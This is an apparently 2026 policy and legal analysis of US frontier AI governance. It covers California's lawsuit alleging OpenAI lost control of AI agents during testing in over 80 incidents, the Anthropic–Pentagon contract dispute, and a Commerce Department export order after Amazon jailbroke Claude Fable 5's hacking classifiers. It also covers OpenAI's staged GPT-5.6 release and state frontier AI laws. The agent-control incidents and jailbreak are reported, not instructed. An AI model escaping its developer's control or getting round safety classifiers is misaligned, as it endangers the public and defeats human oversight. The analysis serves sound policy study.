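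On 16 November Bonta sued the foundation and the company. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). OpenAI can contest these allegations. If they are true, regular meetings did not make OpenAI fully open with the state, and investigators learned of dozens of incidents that the public had not heard about.

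Bonta brought the case under California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, according to the front page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Both laws apply to businesses in general, so he could bring a similar case against a developer that had never been a charity. They also offer remedies that the memorandum lacks, including civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents once for each of the two defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. A court could reach a much larger sum by counting violations differently. But investors valued the company at $852 billion in March 2026, so an order to change how it tests models would probably matter more than the penalties.

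The lawsuit is also evidence against the worry that a government may go easy on a company it has bargained with. Bonta had reserved his other legal rights in the memorandum, and he used them about a year later.

### A duty that rivals do not have

No other leading developer has a comparable agreement with a state, because none of the others is controlled by a charity. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares three leading developers. Alphabet, Google's parent, is an ordinary for-profit corporation. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to hold it to its mission. But Anthropic chose that structure itself, and generally only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose.

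California and Delaware could therefore not have offered Google or Anthropic the same agreement. Google can legally weigh profit against safety when deciding whether to release a model, which OpenAI's directors can't do, even though the two companies' models may pose similar risks. They are treated differently because OpenAI chose in 2015 to register as a charity. The charity laws apply to every nonprofit and both attorneys general published their reasons, so the difference doesn't look like favouritism. But the duty doesn't apply to most of the industry, and a new developer can avoid it by starting as an ordinary company. California's AI safety statute, by contrast, covers large developers whatever their corporate form.

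The agreements give OpenAI an extra committee that can hold up a product, more people to report to, and more ways to end up in court than its rivals have. But the company is much freer than it used to be, because the restructuring removed the cap on investors' returns and opened the way to a stock market listing. It raised $122 billion in March 2026. OpenAI can also point to the agreements when customers or officials ask how seriously it takes safety.

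The foundation gave up its claim to profits above the cap in return for a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion, and the right to more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this gives the foundation a reason to prefer speed when the public might need caution. The safety committee may ignore shareholders' interests, but the foundation it belongs to is now one of the largest shareholders. Lévesque is more pessimistic and concludes that all three companies choose money over mission when the two conflict, whatever their structure. Kolter's two delays are some evidence against this, though a delay may cost far less than a cancellation.

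OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, which will increase the pressure on its directors. In May 2026 a coalition of critics asked Bonta to revisit the agreement before the sale, according to the Economic Security Project. He can't rewrite it without OpenAI's consent. But his promise not to object depended on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information, so proof that it hadn't would strengthen his position. Otherwise he has less leverage than he did in 2025, because OpenAI already has the restructuring it wanted.

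## Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon's contract terms

California and Delaware could bargain with OpenAI because of charity law. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has leverage over developers because it is a huge customer. It can act much like a regulator by putting a condition in all its contracts, which any company that wants the business has to accept even though no legislature has voted on it.

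In a memo on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into all of the department's contracts for AI services. This was close to a uniform rule, since the memo was public and covered every supplier. The law and the department's own policies would set the limits on military AI, and developers could not add their own, although Anthropic wanted to keep two of its limits.

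### The uses that Anthropic refused

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what went wrong. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions.

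In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment of Claude, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Anthropic also thought that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

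The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, called mass surveillance of Americans illegal and said the military had no interest in it or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, DW reported. So the argument was largely about who should decide. Hegseth did not want a supplier to have "veto power" over the military. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department and now helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, later said that Anthropic had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. If so, a commander could reasonably object. An Anthropic spokesperson said the department's last draft contained legal wording that would let officials disregard the safeguards "at will" (Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026)).

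On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

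Michael kept negotiating anyway. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

### What the label does to a business

Hegseth used two laws, one from 2010 that covers the military's sensitive computer systems and the broader Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Both let the government exclude a supplier from contracts and keep its products out of other contractors' supply chains. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of these powers.

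MeriTalk explained that the label stops contractors from using Anthropic's models in their defence work. Hegseth's announcement went much further. Its wording would have barred a company that used Claude only to run a customer-service chatbot from being a defence contractor, an example from Judge Rita Lin quoted in AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed a ban that broad.

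Contractors could not know that in February. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defence. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50% to 100% and cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

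The government's lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's revenue grew that spring. Lin gave this little weight, because by then the court had suspended the measures challenged in that case. But the designation under the 2018 law stayed in force, so the growth suggests that Anthropic could survive the narrower label. The ban on all dealings with defence contractors was the larger threat.

### The contract that OpenAI signed

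OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on 27 February, the day of Trump's order. It published excerpts the next day and additional language on 2 March, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The full contract is not public.

| Subject | What Anthropic wanted | What OpenAI's published terms provide |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Most lawful uses, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes" |
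| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law or department policy requires human control |
| Who runs the model | The department or its contractors | OpenAI, through the cloud |
| Whether the developer can check | No | Yes, according to OpenAI, through its own monitoring software and staff with security clearance |

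OpenAI's weapons term is weaker than Anthropic's. It applies only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the department can change its own policy. OpenAI says the contract fixes the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood when it signed. The contract excerpts give the date of the department's directive on autonomous weapons, but they contain no general clause fixing the other rules. OpenAI relies more on the limit to cloud deployment. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device itself, which the agreement doesn't allow. That is a real obstacle, though perhaps not for a weapon with a reliable data link.

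The two positions are closer on surveillance. The March addition covers data bought from companies, which addresses part of Anthropic's complaint about gaps in the law. But it prohibits only "deliberate" tracking, and Anthropic was also worried about Claude collecting information by accident.

OpenAI's limits may be easier to verify than Anthropic's were, because OpenAI can see at least some of what the department does with its models. The public can't see this, so it has to trust OpenAI to notice a violation and act on it. The remedy OpenAI mentions is ending a contract with a very valuable customer.

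No comparable contract text from Google or xAI appears to be public. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised the same concerns, and OpenAI wrote that other labs had reduced their safeguards for national security work. Neither named the companies or quoted their terms, so the direct comparison covers only Anthropic and OpenAI.

The department had a consistent reason to buy from OpenAI and not Anthropic, since it demanded the same general permission from both and only OpenAI gave it. Its designation of Anthropic as a security risk is harder to justify as consistent. The department's stated fear was that Anthropic might interfere with its own model. But OpenAI runs its model for the military, controls the safety software around it and can update that software at any time, which gives it more day-to-day control than Anthropic had over Claude. If a supplier's power to interfere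 makes it a security risk, OpenAI's arrangement should have been at least as worrying.

OpenAI told the government not to designate Anthropic and asked it to offer all developers the same terms. Michael's email suggests that a similar compromise with Anthropic was possible. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and said the department disliked Anthropic partly because the company had not supported Trump. A competitor's complaint proves little by itself, but Trump had attacked Anthropic as a radical left company when he announced the ban.

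### A supplier's influence as a security risk

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because different courts review designations under the two laws. Both courts had to assess the government's claim that a developer's influence over its model is itself a danger.

Michael made that claim in a four-page memo supporting the designation. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation if it thought someone had crossed one of its red lines. He also cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Anthropic had told the department before the designation that it did not object to that use.

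In the California lawsuit, Anthropic rebutted the warning about mid-operation sabotage with undisputed evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. A deployed model doesn't change, and a new version replaces it only after the department and its cloud providers have tested that version. The government then argued that Anthropic could secretly build unwanted behaviour into a future version. This argument is stronger, since nobody can fully inspect what training has put into a model. But it applies to every developer, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

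On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The 2010 law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and Lin held that Congress had meant hidden attacks, not open disagreement over a contract. The department had also skipped required steps. Its regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it himself. Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond and had retaliated against it for speech that the First Amendment protects.

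On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way, two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The 2018 law is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that no bad motive is necessary. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length, including its statement that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority accepted that Anthropic might have no remote off-switch, but Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and the military can't keep using an old one forever.

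On this reading, almost any safety training could count as manipulation if it makes a model refuse something the military wants. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the words around "manipulate" in the statute, such as "sabotage", point to deliberate deception. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

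The rulings are compatible as interpretations of different statutes, and the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one, but they conflict on the department's motive. Lin cited Michael's memo, which said the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The appeals court agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but decided that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term.

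Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, which suggests that the refusal mattered. But its two restrictions had been in place since 2024, and the department gave it a high-level security clearance while they applied. The final refusal and the public criticism came at almost the same time, so it is hard to say what the department would have done if Anthropic had refused quietly.

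On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted that it would in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* The designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

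### Declining to buy and punishing the seller

Nobody disputes that the Pentagon can choose its suppliers. Lin's ruling lets it drop Claude by lawful means. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court in May that if the model didn't meet the government's needs, the government could choose not to buy it (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)).

Contractors build Claude into products that they sell to the military, and a buyer has a legitimate interest in what those products contain. Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could deal with subcontractors, while the appeals court accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. Reasonable people can disagree about that. But when the government bars contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic, it is using its power to control whom private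 companies deal with, not making a purchasing decision. The order to civilian agencies is also hard to explain as a way to protect military systems.

The government's other conduct makes the security explanation less convincing. Hegseth had threatened both to exclude Anthropic because it was dangerous and to compel its help because that help was necessary. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. Two months later, the Commerce Department restricted exports of two of the company's models. When Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

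In Segerson and Miceli's model, a regulator's threat makes a company accept more protection for the public than it would choose on its own. Here the government used a threat to make a developer remove safety limits. A company in Anthropic's position must weigh its restrictions against losing far more than one contract. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, also complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what could get them designated.

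Congress could remove some of that uncertainty. As of July, a defence bill would have prohibited the government from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). Under the bill, the Pentagon could still insist on "any lawful use" and contract with other companies instead.

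## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models

In June 2026, while Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon's designation in court, the Commerce Department used export control law against the company's two newest models. The order applied only to Anthropic, which needed more than two weeks of negotiation to get it lifted. That same month, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back a model with similar hacking abilities, so it is possible to compare how officials treated two close competitors.

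### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations to find and repair software flaws. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Security researchers call a technique for getting around such safeguards a jailbreak.

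Two days later, Amazon told the government that its researchers had found one. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the warning to a call between Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and White House officials about something else. When Jassy mentioned the finding, they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the frontier models, not only Anthropic's. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason not to raise a false alarm. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

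On Friday, 12 June, officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or take the models down. At 5:21 p.m. the company received an is-informed letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company that it needs an export licence, without making a general rule. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even if they were in the United States or worked for Anthropic, and warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

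Lutnick lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported. Foreign employees of these organizations and of Anthropic could also use it. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of recipients "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and did not mention Fable 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

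### Two accounts of one flaw

David Sacks gave the government's side in a post on X the day after the order. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports him as saying that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that the government acted reluctantly. Sacks considered any bypass that let someone operate a cyberweapon to be serious. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there would have been no order if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or paused access.

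Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was. Amazon's technique got Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities in existing software, which people who defend computer systems do every day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability, and all eight of the other models Anthropic tried could do the same.

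Anthropic ran these tests itself, but some independent experts took its side. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and thought the government's response was far out of line with it. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking officials to lift the restrictions. According to Anthropic, CAISI later tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own evaluators thought highly of the safeguards Fable 5 had when the government acted against it.

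Anthropic's comparison shows that this jailbreak gave an attacker little that weaker models didn't already offer. But it doesn't rule out that a similar technique might have unlocked more in a model that, by the company's own description, outperforms all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that opens up a wide range of harmful behaviour, but officials who had just received an alarming report could not be certain that nobody would find one over the weekend.

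Officials also had older reasons to distrust Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan, drawing on The Washington Post, report that the government had approved 111 organisations for an earlier Mythos model, and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the developer quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

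Accounts of the government's reasons differed. Sacks emphasised the jailbreak. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would get the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Semafor's source mentioned a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used Mythos, but Anthropic said officials never raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. These reasons could all be true, but Anthropic could only fix problems it knew about, and the letter contained no technical details.

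The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes and no details of the threat. According to a source close to the company, Anthropic had told the government several times that Fable 5 was coming out on 9 June, and nobody objected. In a letter of 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick to clarify what notice Anthropic had received (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

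### Is using a model over the internet an export?

American export rules cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, make or use a controlled item. An engineer who emails a controlled blueprint to Toronto has exported it. Showing the blueprint to a Canadian visitor in Texas can also count as an export, called a "deemed export", because the rules treat the release of technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country.

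When someone in Toronto uses Fable 5, their request goes to a data centre, where a computer runs the model and sends back only the answer. The legal dispute is about whether the government can treat this exchange as if the model itself had left the country.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein thought the government's authority was at least plausible. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three things that the government might be controlling:

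- The model's weights are the clearest example of technology. But they stay on the developer's servers, so a control on them would affect Anthropic's foreign employees and not its ordinary users.
- Some of the model's answers might also be technology, if they contain information that someone needs to build or use a hacking tool.
- Access to the running model is the hardest to fit into the rules, which have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet.

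The second theory would justify blocking dangerous answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters could do this.

Rozenshtein wrote before the text of Lutnick's letter was public. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a later essay on the journal's blog, is more sceptical because the letter covers the models themselves and does not mention their answers. The essay also cites a 2016 rule under which potential access to technology is not a release. The government could reply that foreign companies can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers, a process called distillation. But the essay points out that the rules on deemed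 exports exclude the version of a program that computers run, even though skilled programmers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

The Commerce Department's past guidance also weakens the case that it has the power to control remote access. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, its export bureau advised companies that giving customers remote access to software was not an export, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The bill suggests that many lawmakers thought the department lacked this power, but it doesn't prove that they were right, because Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power that an agency already has.

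Lutnick relied on two provisions, each with a weakness. One is a regulation on military intelligence users in particular countries, but he applied it to every foreigner, including citizens of American allies. The other is a part of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. The four House members asked whether the department had followed the act's requirements for interagency review and public notice.

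Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no interagency review was required. He explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but that an is-informed letter does not need their formal approval (S&P Global, 2026). His explanation answers the question about the regulation, but it is less clear that it answers the members' question about the act.

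Kessler also denied that the decision was "based on a phone call". He said it rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, and he named CAISI as the body that assesses models. His account gives some support to the worry that CAISI's test results could reach the officials who impose export controls.

No judge ruled on the order, so the government can use the same legal theory again without having defended it in court. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June and asked the court to cancel the order. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from the law firm that represented it. Anthropic had strong reasons to negotiate instead of suing. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*,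 notes that the company was preparing to go public and that open hostility with the administration could have interfered with those plans.

### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic's commitments appear in two documents dated 30 June, Lutnick's letter and the company's own announcement. The letter contains three commitments, according to DW, which cited a copy seen by Reuters. The announcement's commitments are more detailed.

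| Undertaking | Where it appears | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and address security risks | Commerce letter | Officials, but the letter sets no standard for success |
| Work with the government on protocols for current and future models | Commerce letter | Officials, and the public only if someone publishes the protocols |
| Report malicious activity to the government | Commerce letter | Officials see the reports but may not know what is missing |
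| Give officials early access to major new models and their safeguards | Anthropic's announcement | Officials, though it is unclear who decides which models qualify |
| Investigate significant jailbreaks quickly and tell the government | Anthropic's announcement | Officials, and partly the researchers who report jailbreaks |
| Provide staff and a "significant" amount of computing power for joint research | Anthropic's announcement | Officials, but the announcement gives no figure |
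| Work with other companies on a shared voluntary standard | Anthropic's announcement | Anyone, once the companies publish it |

The vaguest of Anthropic's commitments, those in Lutnick's letter, have the strongest enforcement. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke them or if circumstances changed. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter has no criteria for doing so and gives the company no right to a hearing or an appeal. The firm had represented Legion, so it is not neutral, but its criticism is accurate on the public terms. Anthropic's own announcement is more specific but has no penalty attached.

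Anthropic had already carried out the undertaking that was easiest to test, which was to train a new classifier. It says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. CAISI tested the classifier, and Anthropic started a programme for outside researchers to report new jailbreaks. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. If Anthropic is right that the technique only gave access to routine defensive work, the order's main technical result was a slightly worse product. But the classifier blocked a way to obtain a cyberweapon if Sacks is right. The government's evidence isn't public, so outsiders can't tell which account is closer to the truth.

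Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. A jailbreak would score higher if it helped an attacker more than existing tools do, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to use, and was easy to discover. With such a scale in June, Anthropic and the government could have argued about a few specific scores instead of whether the flaw was "serious", and the same scoring would have applied to GPT-5.5.

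### OpenAI's staged release

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 when the government shut down Fable 5. The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and science policy asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of approved customers. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

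OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, it gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations. It did not disclose who they were or what kinds of organisations they were, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI gave a milder account to Roytburg and Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, saying that it shared names and the government gave feedback.

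CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a wide launch. A White House official objected to that description in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*: "No such permission is required or granted". OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after talking to the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), but the article doesn't say what they were.

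If OpenAI was free to ignore the request, the official was right that it didn't need permission. But OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's models off the market, and it held its own model back for 13 days despite disagreeing with the process. Outsiders also know less about how this episode ended than about how Anthropic's did, because Reuters saw the letter listing Anthropic's commitments, while no comparable document about GPT-5.6 has become public.

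### Did the government treat the two companies alike?

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Export licence requirement, with criminal and civil penalties | Request from two White House offices |
| Notice | 90 minutes by Anthropic's account, three days after the launch | Talks began before 12 June and continued until the launch |
| Duration | 14 days before some customers regained Mythos 5, and 18 before the controls on both models ended | 13 days between the limited and general releases |
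| Who lost access | Every user, though the order named only foreigners | Nobody who already had it, but most customers had to wait |
| Stated reasons | A jailbreak, and possible use by foreign military intelligence | Hacking ability similar to that of Mythos |
| Public evidence of risk | Amazon's finding, which Anthropic says weaker models could match | OpenAI's own tests of the model's hacking ability |

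The delays were similar in length, but Anthropic was treated much more harshly. It had to withdraw a product people were already using, under threat of prosecution, and its foreign employees lost access too.

Part of the difference has an innocent explanation. An administration official told Axios the day after the order that other models didn't surpass Mythos's level, and that any model at or above it would have to go through the administration. This explains why GPT-5.5 stayed on the market even though it could reproduce Amazon's results. Two weeks later officials restricted OpenAI's next model, which is the best evidence that they were applying a standard and not just punishing Anthropic. They didn't need an order because OpenAI agreed to their request, whereas Anthropic, by the government's account, had refused a request.

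OpenAI's and Anthropic's models posed similar but not identical risks. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described the strongest version of GPT-5.6 as competitive with an earlier Mythos model on one hacking test. That version had also found flaws in two web browsers but had not produced a complete working attack by itself. Roytburg and Nolan judged it slightly behind Mythos 5. No serious jailbreak of GPT-5.6 had been reported, though fewer people had been able to look for one.

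The short notice is harder to explain. OpenAI had weeks to discuss its launch with officials. Anthropic had also told officials about its launch and helped them test the model beforehand, but it apparently had only hours to respond when the officials changed their minds. Amazon's report could justify a quick decision, but a 90-minute deadline left Anthropic little time to show officials its tests of other models.

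The history between Anthropic and the administration strengthens the suspicion. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had tried to exclude Anthropic from military work, celebrated the export order. Sacks said the order had nothing to do with earlier disputes. But in September, when Axios asked whether he trusted Amodei, Lutnick replied, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) credits much of the improvement to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder who got on better with officials. Lutnick had addressed his letters easing the controls to Brown, not Amodei.

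Lutnick's remark was about trust in a company. Some trust is relevant to risk, because officials depend on developers to report problems. But the remark is an odd way to describe the end of a technical safety review, since a developer's models don't become safer when the government likes its negotiator more.

The evidence therefore doesn't prove favouritism, and the treatment of OpenAI counts against it. But an outsider can't rule it out, because the government published no criteria for the "Mythos level" and no evaluation of either model, and Anthropic had no independent body to which it could quickly appeal. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggested in June that a simple remedy would be for the Commerce Department to publish guidance on the threat, on what a company must do about it, and on whether other models would face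 the same restrictions.

### Acting before there is a rule

Officials had a reasonable case for acting first, because a working jailbreak of a powerful hacking model could do damage within hours. The government's trusted source was a large cloud provider with strong reason to protect its investment. Anthropic could also turn the models back on if the alarm proved false, whereas nobody can recall a model once its weights are on the internet. Benno Kass, a Commerce Department spokesman, told Semafor that the department had addressed its concerns "in just two weeks".

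The order did harm even though it was temporary. Organisations using Mythos 5 to repair their software lost it for two weeks. Rozenshtein noted that a control on foreign employees could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Officials could probably have reduced the harm with a narrower order, for example one that restricted Fable 5 but let existing users keep Mythos 5, since the jailbreak concerned only Fable's safeguards.

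The need for speed also doesn't explain why no general rule followed. Just Security notes that the department's letters to chip companies have often come before broader public restrictions. Mayer Brown describes how officials could do the same for AI models by publishing a control in a temporary category of the export list once they know which technical abilities worry them. The control would take over from the letter after the first few days, and every developer would know the threshold.

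Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted a standard process, but their requests differed. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute with a fair and transparent process. By the end of June it was also asking for regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers. OpenAI asked for a "repeatable process" that it would help the administration develop, and did not want government control over access to become the long-term default.

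Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on frontier releases. For now, he pointed companies to the voluntary framework in the June executive order. When a member asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

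## The frontier AI laws of California and New York

Three states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed general rules for frontier developers. The California and New York laws mostly require disclosure and give no official the power to hold back a model. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

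Lawmakers in California and New York had proposed stronger bills. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, eight California members of Congress had told him that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical". In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments, which became law in March 2026. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version dropped outside audits and whistleblower protection and lowered the fines. The amendments replaced the original text with one that closely follows California's law.

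### What developers must do

Both laws cover a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts operations used for later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. The heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

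A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about the risk, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased weights. It must also cover models the company uses only internally. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in one of a few listed ways. These include help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control.

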